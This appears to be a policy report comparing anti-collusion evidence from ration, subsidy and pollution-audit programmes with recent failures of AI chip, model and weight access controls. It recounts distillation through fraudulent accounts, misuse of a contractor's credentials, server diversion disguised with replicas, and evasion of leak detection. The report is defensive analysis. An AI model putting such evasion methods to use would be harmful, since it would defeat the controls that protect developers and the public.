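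Counting reports before and after a change in inspectors' pay doesn't show whether the change reduced crime, because reports may fall when fewer people commit crimes or when more inspectors take bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing inspectors on different pay at the same time. Suppose most inspectors have a medium pay premium, while a few have a low or a high one, equally far from the middle. The low group reports violations on 2% of visits, the medium group on 5% and the high group on 12%. The low and high groups average 7%, more than the medium group, so moving a few more inspectors to the two extremes in equal numbers should reduce crime without costing more. The comparison is valid only for small changes, since people will adjust their bribes after a large one.

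Paying colleagues different amounts for the same work may seem unfair, and inspectors who resent it may become easier to bribe. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest varying scrutiny instead. An honest inspector loses nothing from more frequent government checks, but a briber still can't tell how much an inspector stands to lose by taking a bribe. They compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knows that some inspectors are police officers has reason to hesitate before offering any inspector a bribe.

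The need to agree on a price is a weakness in collusion, but all of this is theory and doesn't show that a real agency could keep the differences secret for long. The idea is likely to work better where inspectors rotate among many sites than where the same inspector visits the same dealer for years and they learn each other's circumstances.

### Complaints that nobody can trace

Dealers can also silence people with threats. A shop assistant who knows about the missing grain may say nothing because the dealer would fire her, and a customer may fear getting even less next month. Ortner and Chassang describe companion work by Chassang and the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel, in which a wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against anyone who reports him. The remedy is for the government to respond to complaints in a way that doesn't reveal whether anyone complained.

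For example, suppose somebody complains about 5% of shops. If the government inspects only those shops, each dealer it visits knows that someone has complained. If it also inspects a random 20% of the remaining shops, it visits another 19% of the total, and only about one visit in five follows a complaint (5 ÷ 24). A dealer who punishes his assistant after every visit will usually punish someone who said nothing, and threats deter people less if they are punished whether or not they complain. The extra inspections cost money, but they may also find violations that nobody reported.

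Another proposal, which Ortner and Chassang trace to the economist Kaushik Basu, is to make it legal to pay a bribe for something the payer is already entitled to, while keeping it a crime for the official to take it. Once the official has done his part, the payer could report him without fear of prosecution, so he would risk being reported by anyone who had paid him such a bribe. This would suit the ration customer whose dealer demands money to update her record. It makes less sense for a smuggler who bribes an inspector, because legalising that payment would remove one of the risks of smuggling.

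### Who hires the auditor

Researchers measured a collusive audit system in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and then changed it. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement produced something close to a market in favourable reports.

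Judging by the prices they charged, some auditors probably never took the samples for their reports, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Taking and testing the samples for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

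An auditor and a factory could both benefit from a lenient report without a bribe. An auditor known for leniency got the contract and could hope to get it again, while the factory got a report that kept the regulator away. The factory had reason to want such a report because the regulator did act on its own evidence. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

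The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
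- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Even with a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who files many false readings will probably have at least one of them rechecked. If the auditor files false readings for ten factories and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that none is rechecked is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

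Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories in the control group, whose auditors didn't know this could happen. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Honest measurements don't cluster like that, so the auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good.

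Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. In the treatment group the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some false reporting remained. For suspended particles, 39% of the treatment auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, which fits with the regulator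 reserving its harshest penalties for them.

### What the Gujarat trial leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the lottery can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Rechecks do little if the factory can still reward leniency with next year's contract, and so does random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling. A higher fee alone does little because the auditor can keep it and still take a bribe. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

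Their cost figures also suggest that the fee wasn't enough. Doing the work properly would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. So an auditor who thought only about this year's profit and expected no consequences would usually have kept inventing numbers. The second-year bonus appears to have improved accuracy further, but the evidence for that doesn't come from the lottery.

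About 30% of factories in each group didn't submit an audit in the first year, so the results on honesty cover only those that did. Factories with something to hide might have chosen not to submit, but submission rates were similar in both groups, and the results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of factories that were missing.

A more serious limit is that the Gujarat trial lasted only two years. It shows that a collusive system can quickly become much more honest, but not that it will stay honest. Ortner and Chassang treat honest inspection as typical of the short run and bribery as typical of the long run, since people need time to learn which inspectors will take money. A factory that is assigned an unfamiliar auditor every year may eventually learn how to approach strangers, and one that expects a visit from an engineering college may try to befriend the college.

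Evidence from other industries suggests that who pays also matters outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues mention research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Telling recipients what they are due

Recipients can be witnesses too, because they know how much they took home. But they can't object to getting too little if they don't know how much they're entitled to. Indonesia tested the effect of having the government tell them.

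Indonesia's subsidised rice programme, Raskin, entitled 17.5 million poor households to buy 15 kg of rice a month for 1,600 rupiah a kilo, about a fifth of the market price. Village officials collected the rice and the payments with little supervision. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) found that eligible households received only about a third of the subsidy meant for them. Some rice disappeared, some went to households that weren't on the list, and officials charged 42% more than the set price. Only 30% of eligible households knew they were on the list.

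In 2012 the government was considering sending cards to these households and wanted evidence before doing so nationwide, according to J-PAL's *Empowering Citizens with Information*. A lottery chose 378 of 572 villages in three provinces to receive the cards by post. Each card showed that the household was eligible and how much rice it could buy, and in some villages it also showed the official price. In half of the card villages, the government publicly posted the list of eligible households and announced the cards over the mosque loudspeaker.

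Researchers surveyed households two, eight and 18 months later. Eligible households in card villages received 26% more subsidy than those in other villages (95% confidence interval roughly 16% to 36%). Ineligible households received no less, so the extra rice must have come from rice that had previously gone missing. Estimates of the fall in leakage range from 33% to 58%, depending on the method, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate is about 4% to 62%.

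These gains came even though many cards never arrived. Eligible households in card villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have received a card than households elsewhere. If the cards helped only those who got them, the effect on each of those households was about three times as large.

Printing the price nearly doubled the gain. Officials handed over more rice at the old price instead of charging less. Banerjee and colleagues see this as a sign of bargaining, because villagers care about the total value they receive, and giving extra rice to those with cards was cheaper for officials than lowering the price for everyone. If officials had mainly feared an inspection from the capital, they would have had more reason to charge the legal price.

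Adding public announcements doubled the gain from cards alone. The announcements helped more cards reach people, but households that had a card also did better in villages with announcements. People there knew their own rights and knew that their neighbours did too. It is easier for an official to tell one woman that the government sent too little rice this month than to tell a crowd that has read the same list. Villages with cards also saw more protests.

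The trial is good evidence about how to counter insiders who steal from recipients together. Several local officials shared control of the rice in most villages, so theft may often have required more than one of them to cooperate or at least stay silent. But the researchers measured missing rice rather than collusion, so they can't say how often officials colluded to take it.

The cards would not stop a recipient who is part of the scheme, because a cardholder who sells her ration to the dealer for a share of the proceeds already knows what she is due. Banerjee and colleagues also mention a risk found in India's rural work program: officials who expect to lose an illegal income may steal more while they can. In Indonesia, the extra subsidy that households received over 18 months was still worth more than seven times what the cards cost.

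### Taking the subsidy out of the distributor's hands

A government can also remove the distributor's profit from diverting goods. India's cooking gas reform did this by paying the subsidy to households instead of lowering the price of the cylinder. If the subsidy is 200 rupees, a distributor who received subsidized cylinders could sell one to a restaurant at the full price and keep the 200 rupees. After the reform he has to buy and sell every cylinder at the full price, so he earns no more from a restaurant than from a household.

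According to Muralidharan and colleagues, Barnwal's study found that the reform reduced diversion by 15 to 19%. This diversion was mostly a fraud that a distributor could commit alone by inventing customers, and the study doesn't show what happened where a real household took part. A real household could still order a cylinder for a restaurant and share the 200 rupees that arrived in its account. The distributor would need the household's consent for each cylinder because he would no longer control the money, but he may be able to buy that consent easily if the household cooks with wood.

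Muralidharan and colleagues describe the scheme's suspension as part of a recurring pattern in India of major anti-corruption reforms giving way to political pressure. A reform that removes distributors' illegal income gives every dishonest distributor a reason to oppose it, and joint opposition may be the only kind of collusion the reform makes easier.

### Which measures have evidence against collusion

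The ranking below counts evidence about agreements between people, not about fraud in general, because a measure that works well against a lone thief can fail against two people who cooperate.

| Measure | Best evidence | Who was cooperating | Strength against collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns and pays inspectors, and others recheck their work | Lottery among 473 factories | Auditor and factory | Strong over two years |
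| Recipients learn publicly what they are due | Lottery among 572 villages | Perhaps several officials, with recipients as victims | Moderate, and none if recipients take part |
| The subsidy goes straight to the recipient | Purchases before and after a national reform | Mostly nobody, since distributors invented customers | Weak |
| Inspectors' pay or scrutiny differs in secret | Mathematical model | Inspector and offender | Untested |
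| Complaints can't be traced | Mathematical model | People silenced by threats | Untested |

The Gujarat trial comes first because its researchers measured the false reports that auditors and factories both wanted, and saw the same audit firms behave differently under different rules. The trial gives some support to choosing at random who approves access to model weights, although it didn't test random assignment by itself. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors falsely reported three in ten readings as within the pollution limit, even though professional certification, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence were all in force.

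Direct payment ranks above the two theoretical ideas only because it has been tried in a real market, where it reduced diversion. Someone mainly worried about bribed inspectors would have more reason to try secret differences in scrutiny, which at least address that problem. These are also easy to try, because an agency that already repeats some inspections can recheck a few inspectors' work much more often than the rest without telling anyone which inspectors it chose.

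A government copying the Gujarat design would have to guard against bribery in the lottery that matches auditors to factories. The research team ran the lottery in Gujarat and had no reason to cheat. In an ordinary agency, an official would run it, and a factory could bribe that official to send a lenient auditor. One bribe might then replace separate arrangements with each auditor. Holding the draw in public and posting the results before any auditor sets out would make this harder, for the same reason that the loudspeaker made it harder to cheat Indonesian villagers.

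## Where AI access controls have failed: at the recipient or at the distributor

Researchers have tested fingerprint scanners and auditors in randomized trials, but not the controls on AI chips and models. The evidence on AI controls comes from individual failures that a company, a journalist or a prosecutor has made public. These cases show where particular controls failed, but not how much access is diverted overall. Providers should spend more on identity checks if most of the cases began with a customer using a false name, but better checks would have prevented little if most began with somebody the provider had correctly identified.

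Five cases came to light or reached a verdict in 2026. Two concern the use of Anthropic's models, one AI servers, and two confidential information at Google and OpenAI. Only the Google case has led to a conviction, and none is a proven theft of model weights.

### 24,000 false customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of the company's Claude models. The method, called distillation, trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects that competitors distilled Claude through accounts that hid who they were.

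The control was Anthropic's ban on customers in China, which the company justifies by citing legal, regulatory and security risks, according to The Hacker News (2026). None of the three developers had authorised access, so they had to make each account look like someone else's. This is identity fraud, similar to registering invented households for rations.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a secondary summary, attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If those figures are right, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was responsible for about 1% of the total.

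The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer might make that many in a month or two, so a limit on each account would have caught few of them without also catching honest customers. Identity checks could have helped by making false accounts more expensive. If a check had added $100 to the cost of each account, opening 24,000 would have cost an extra $2.4 million. The developers could have saved money by using only 1,000 accounts, but each would have needed 16,000 exchanges, which is much easier to notice.

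Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges from its own records. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how it identified who was behind them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions (Just Security). That gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI is also a competitor and no court has tested either claim.

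AI Productivity reports that the developers used commercial proxy services, which pass on a customer's requests so that they seem to come from somewhere else. A proxy service is therefore a distributor, but it is an insider only if Anthropic had authorised it. Anthropic's accusation concerns fraudulent accounts, not a trusted reseller or employee. The developers and the proxies may well have worked together, but there is no public evidence that an insider helped them.

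The developers also got less than a thief with the weights would have. They received only the model's answers, and Anthropic could cut off access by closing the accounts. It couldn't take back the 16 million exchanges, or whatever abilities the developers' own models had already learned from them.

### A contractor's login

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a small group of vetted organisations under Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, and Anthropic didn't intend the model for public use (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

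About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that member's credentials to gain access.

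Fortune (2026) adds that, besides using the credentials, the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If a correct guess was enough to reach the model, the vendor's system had authenticated the contractor without checking whether the contractor was authorised to use Mythos. A stricter identity check wouldn't fix that. The system would need a list of which people may use which models, and would have to refuse everyone else, even if they knew the model's location.

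Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted at the time that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got access, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access.

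The live demonstration makes it fairly credible that outsiders used the model, and Anthropic didn't deny it in its statement. The evidence that they didn't use it for cyberattacks is much weaker, because that claim comes from the same unnamed person, and anyone close enough to the group to know this may also want to protect it. It is also unclear whether the contractor knowingly shared the credentials. That seems more likely than not, since the contractor belonged to the forum. If so, an insider and several outsiders colluded to defeat the vetting.

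The vetting may have worked. However carefully Anthropic examined Apple and Goldman Sachs, it would have learned nothing about a member of an online forum who worked at a different firm. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* highlights the risk of restricting a model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. The criticism is reasonable, since a developer that lets an outside company run part of the access system depends on that company's permissions and logs. But developers also need outsiders to test their models, because a model evaluated only by its developer poses a different risk. A vendor could keep its access under tighter rules, with a separate login for each evaluator, an expiry date, and logs that go straight to the developer.

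Better logs might have revealed the group sooner, because its members probably asked the model about things unrelated to evaluation. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the problem from journalists rather than its own monitoring.

### Servers that were there only for the inspector

Prosecutors describe collusion most fully in the server case. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment against three men over servers containing advanced AI chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Everything that follows is alleged, and the defendants are presumed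 innocent.

The department didn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed that the three were associated with it. Prosecutors have not charged the company (CRN, *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). Supermicro put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the broker, whom it called a contractor (Fox News). Liaw also left the board (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026).

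Selling the servers to China required a licence from the Commerce Department, which nobody had, and the manufacturer's compliance team had to be satisfied about the end user. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang got round both controls by having a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records showing that the servers were staying with the buyer.

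An identity check on the buyer would have shown a real company with real executives. The stated destination of the servers was false, and the manufacturer's own senior staff were among those who vouched for it. The manufacturer had split authority between its salespeople and its compliance team, but the compliance team relied on evidence from the salespeople and their customer.

Between 2024 and 2025, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The Justice Department says "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period but gives no total. It says at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Some news reports treat the full $2.5 billion as the value smuggled to China.

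Even the smaller figure, $510 million, would buy 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips if a server cost $300,000 and held eight chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the round figure used earlier, those chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in less than nine days. The price and the number of chips per server are assumptions, so this is only a guide to the scale.

By the time the manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, prosecutors say, the defendants had replaced the real servers with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the replicas again, moving labels and serial numbers onto them and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The Justice Department doesn't say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors or how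 the investigation began.

An inspector who only counts servers or reads their labels can miss replicas. To detect them, the inspector could pick some servers at random, switch them on and verify the chips' identities using their built-in keys. A replica with no working chip would fail this test. Remote location checks would also catch such replicas, provided that someone treats a missing response as a warning.

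Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the factories that hired them, but in the server case prosecutors accuse the defendants of deceiving the compliance team and the Commerce Department, not of bribing them. More independent inspectors wouldn't have helped much, because the Commerce inspectors already had no reason to please the buyer. They needed to see evidence the buyer hadn't arranged for them, and the alleged preparations before the visit suggest that a surprise inspection would have made the deception harder.

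The two inspections weren't independent checks either, because a replica that fools one inspector who looks only at boxes and labels will probably fool the next. A second inspection would be more useful if it checked something else, such as the warehouse's shipping records or a data centre's electricity use.

### The engineer who took Google's documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on Google's systems for training large AI models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that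 makes thousands of chips work together. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they weren't model weights.

During the same period, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another company, without telling Google about either. He pitched investors on building an adapted copy of Google's AI supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

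Google had many of the controls that security engineers recommend. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, which draws on the original indictment, lists two-factor authentication, checks on every device that joined the network, and limits on which employees could access the most sensitive files. Google also logged file transfers and ran software meant to detect confidential data leaving the network. Ding passed the identity checks because he was a real employee using his own identity, and he had permission to read the files he took. Prosecutors said he evaded the detection software by changing the form of the documents before he uploaded them.

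Limits on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped him. If a page takes up 50 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 100 megabytes, which is a tenth of the monthly allowance RAND describes for researchers who work with weights (1 gigabyte).

Google found some of the uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* (2024) reports that an internal investigator confronted Ding, who said he had kept the files as evidence of his work. Google called the FBI after learning that he had presented his company at an investor conference in China. The delay matters more than the arrest because he could have passed the documents to anyone in the meantime.

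While Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google's office several times to make it look as though he was at work, according to prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The badge reader confirmed that the badge was genuine but could not identify the person carrying it. If the intern understood the purpose, the two colluded to defeat the attendance check, though that wouldn't make the intern a party to the theft.

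In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the guilty verdicts on all seven espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions between May 2022 and April 2023 would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found too little evidence of intentional collusion with that government. The seven trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding is appealing.

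On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it didn't reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

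Identity checks may fail to deter insiders even when the company knows exactly whom to accuse, as Google did. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding got less than a year in total. An employee who expects a similar sentence and a large reward may decide to take the risk, especially if detection takes a year and a half.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used for confidential discussions. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, nine days later, and the company dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

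Alfozan was authorised to be in the building but not in the conference room where a hidden recorder was found, according to the complaint described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The room had no camera when somebody installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan nearby about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and looking behind the television.

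The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Recording conversations wouldn't require access to any of these. Even if a system requires three signatures to copy the weights, people may still discuss its weaknesses in a room that any employee can enter.

The public description of the case has changed several times. In October, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. They suggested he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). The judge kept him in custody as a flight risk. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted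 for a foreign government.

At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge nevertheless ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). On 3 December, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted the judge to revoke the bond. Alfozan's lawyer said he had complied with its conditions.

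The prosecutors' statements conflict less than they seem to. An engineer may have confidential material on a computer because his job requires it, so finding it there doesn't prove that he stole it. The recordings are harder to interpret, because Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* dates the recorder's installation to around 28 September, only two days before staff found it. Dozens of meetings would be a lot to record in one room in that time, so some of the recordings may be older or come from elsewhere, possibly including meetings he was entitled to attend. The trial should clarify this. It is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

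Nobody has publicly accused a colleague of helping him. On present evidence, the case involves one person who allegedly exceeded his access, and OpenAI caught it because somebody found the device.

### Sorting the failures

The table classifies each case by its most important failure. "Distributor complicity" means the people responsible for selling or delivering access took part in the scheme. "True identity misused" means someone else used a real person's access.

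| Failure type | Case | Who held authorised access | How it came to light | State of the evidence | Collusion with an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Accounts used to copy Claude | None of the three developers | Anthropic identified the accounts | Anthropic's allegation | None shown |
| True identity misused | Claude Mythos Preview | An evaluator at an outside contractor | Unnamed source told Bloomberg | Press report with a demonstration; Anthropic investigating | Reported |
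| Distributor complicity | Servers sent to China | Manufacturer's staff and the buyer | Not disclosed | Indictment | Alleged |
| Lone insider | Google documents | Ding | Google found uploads and learned of his company | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appeal pending | None shown in the theft itself |
| Lone insider | OpenAI recorder | Alfozan, for the building but not the room | Staff found the device | Criminal charge; not-guilty plea | None alleged |

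Two of the five cases, the servers and Mythos, involve collusion with an insider, though it is not proven in either. Ding's badge arrangement could count as a third, but it hid where he was and had no direct part in taking the documents.

Some cases could fit in more than one row. The false accounts may have depended on proxy services, which are distributors even if Anthropic never approved them. The server buyer gave its true name but lied about the destination, so that case would belong in the first row if any false statement about the recipient counted as identity fraud. Even then, controls failed in three other cases although the provider or employer had correctly identified the person whose access mattered.

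On where controls fail, these cases therefore support the concern about insiders and distributors. Checking new customers more carefully would have helped most against the 24,000 accounts. It would have done little to stop the evaluator, the two engineers or the manufacturer's senior staff, who had already passed whatever checks their employers made. But identity checks may also have prevented many frauds that nobody heard about, and a list of failures can't include those.

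### Why five cases don't give a rate

These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they don't include the total number of people who had access. One dishonest evaluator would be alarming if Anthropic's contractors employed ten people with similar access, but much less so if they employed 10,000. The cases also lack a common unit. One involves 24,000 accounts, another a single login, and another $510 million worth of servers. These figures can't be meaningfully added together, and counting each as one case makes them look equally important.

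The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because prosecutors prefer charges they can prove, companies choose which incidents to disclose, and journalists need people who will talk. Suppose 20 lone insiders and 20 colluding groups steal something in a year. If investigators catch half of the lone insiders but only a tenth of the groups, because colluders cover for one another, the public hears of ten lone insiders and two groups. Collusion then seems to account for about 17% of thefts, when its true share is 50%.

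Detection could also be biased toward groups, because a group has more members who can boast, quarrel or talk to a reporter, as someone did about Mythos. If groups and lone thieves are equally common, and investigators catch half of the groups but a tenth of the lone thieves, collusion will appear to account for 83% of thefts. Both results are consistent with the same amount of theft, so two cases out of five are almost no evidence of how common collusion is.

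A developer could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of its vetted accounts, whether or not they looked suspicious. If it checked 300 and found no misuse, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. At a higher rate, a sample that size would include at least one case more than 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes the examiner would recognise misuse. The Mythos contractor would have passed a check that only confirmed each user's name, and the replicas in the warehouse would have passed a count of boxes.

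## How far evidence from food and cash programmes carries over to AI

Five cases are too few to show which AI access checks work, so designers have to borrow evidence from other fields. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) draws on nuclear inspections, finance and the certification of sustainable commodities. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with banks, airlines and telephone companies. Published comparisons with ration shops are hard to find, so the case for applying their lessons to AI depends on reasoning. How far those lessons apply differs for chips, rented compute, model access and weights.

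### Recipients who won't complain

Researchers in Jharkhand and Indonesia learned how much aid was missing by asking households what they had received. The same method would fail for diverted chips, rented compute or a borrowed login, because recipients who shouldn't have them would lie. With stolen weights, the interviewer wouldn't know whom to ask. Only a cheated customer, such as the university that received less than it was due, has a reason to complain.

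Diversion can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody complains. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act describes the Bureau of Industry and Security and the chip industry as "largely in the dark" about how widespread diversion is. It took an independent firm's teardown of a Huawei chip for them to learn that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips for Huawei, which the brief calls an enormous violation.

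Paid informants could partly replace the missing complaints. The bill would give them 10 to 30% of the fine when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The bureau can fine an offender up to twice the value of the sale, so a $10 million sale could bring a $20 million fine and earn the informant $2 million to $6 million. That is probably more than conspirators would pay a warehouse worker to stay silent, though perhaps not more than a reseller's owner expects to make. Tips about small sales would earn nothing. At $50,000 a chip, the largest fine for selling ten chips would be $1 million, and the penalty must exceed that amount for the informant to be paid.

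### Mistakes that a provider can't undo

When a ration dealer steals grain in June, the government can send less in July. Cloud providers and developers can similarly limit a loss by closing an account, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

Diverted chips keep working for whoever has them. A thousand chips running all year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, about three times the 2.8 million in the earlier training example. Refusing the reseller's next order does not stop anyone from using those chips, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that diverted compute "cannot be easily tracked or reclaimed". Weights are harder still to control, because each recipient can make more copies and there is no next delivery to reduce.

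A ration programme that cuts diversion from 20% to 10% has improved, because every extra kilo that arrives feeds somebody. A similar cut does less to protect model weights, because a single leak can give a thief the whole model. Suppose 50 employees can copy a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of doing so for a thief in any year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). A safeguard that halves each employee's chance lowers the five-year chance only to 71%. To get it below 5%, the company would have to make each employee about fifty times less likely to leak. Smartcards reduced leakage in Andhra Pradesh's work programme by 41%, which would be a poor result for model weights.

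These numbers are invented, and a delay still helps if the model becomes outdated in the meantime. Small losses of chips and compute are easier to tolerate when the worry is that someone will train a very large model, which takes a lot of both. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute. Misuse of a restricted model could also take only a few hours. A provider therefore has to decide which use it fears before it can decide how much diversion to accept.

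### Better records, and richer distributors

Rented compute is much easier to monitor than grain because the provider's own machines record its use. A developer that runs its own model has similar records of requests. Chips produce no such record until someone installs and connects them, so a remote location check can't detect a box of chips that goes missing in transit. Copying weights leaves a trace only if the developer monitors the route used to copy them.

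Even a good meter can undercount a customer's compute. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the cloud provider would multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the time and the share of that speed the customer used. If the provider can't measure that share, it can assume a standard figure or estimate the compute from power use. For 1,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second over 30 days, an assumed share of 30% gives 7.8 × 10²³ operations, but if the customer actually used 60%, the true total is twice that. A customer can also split its work among several providers, each of which can measure only the part it hosts. Jharkhand didn't have this second problem because it assigned each household to a single shop.

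India had more than 527,000 ration shops when Muralidharan and colleagues studied them. Nvidia's chips pass through only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, so a government could watch each one closely. But the distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many more small resellers around the world, and inspecting them all would be more like inspecting India's ration shops.

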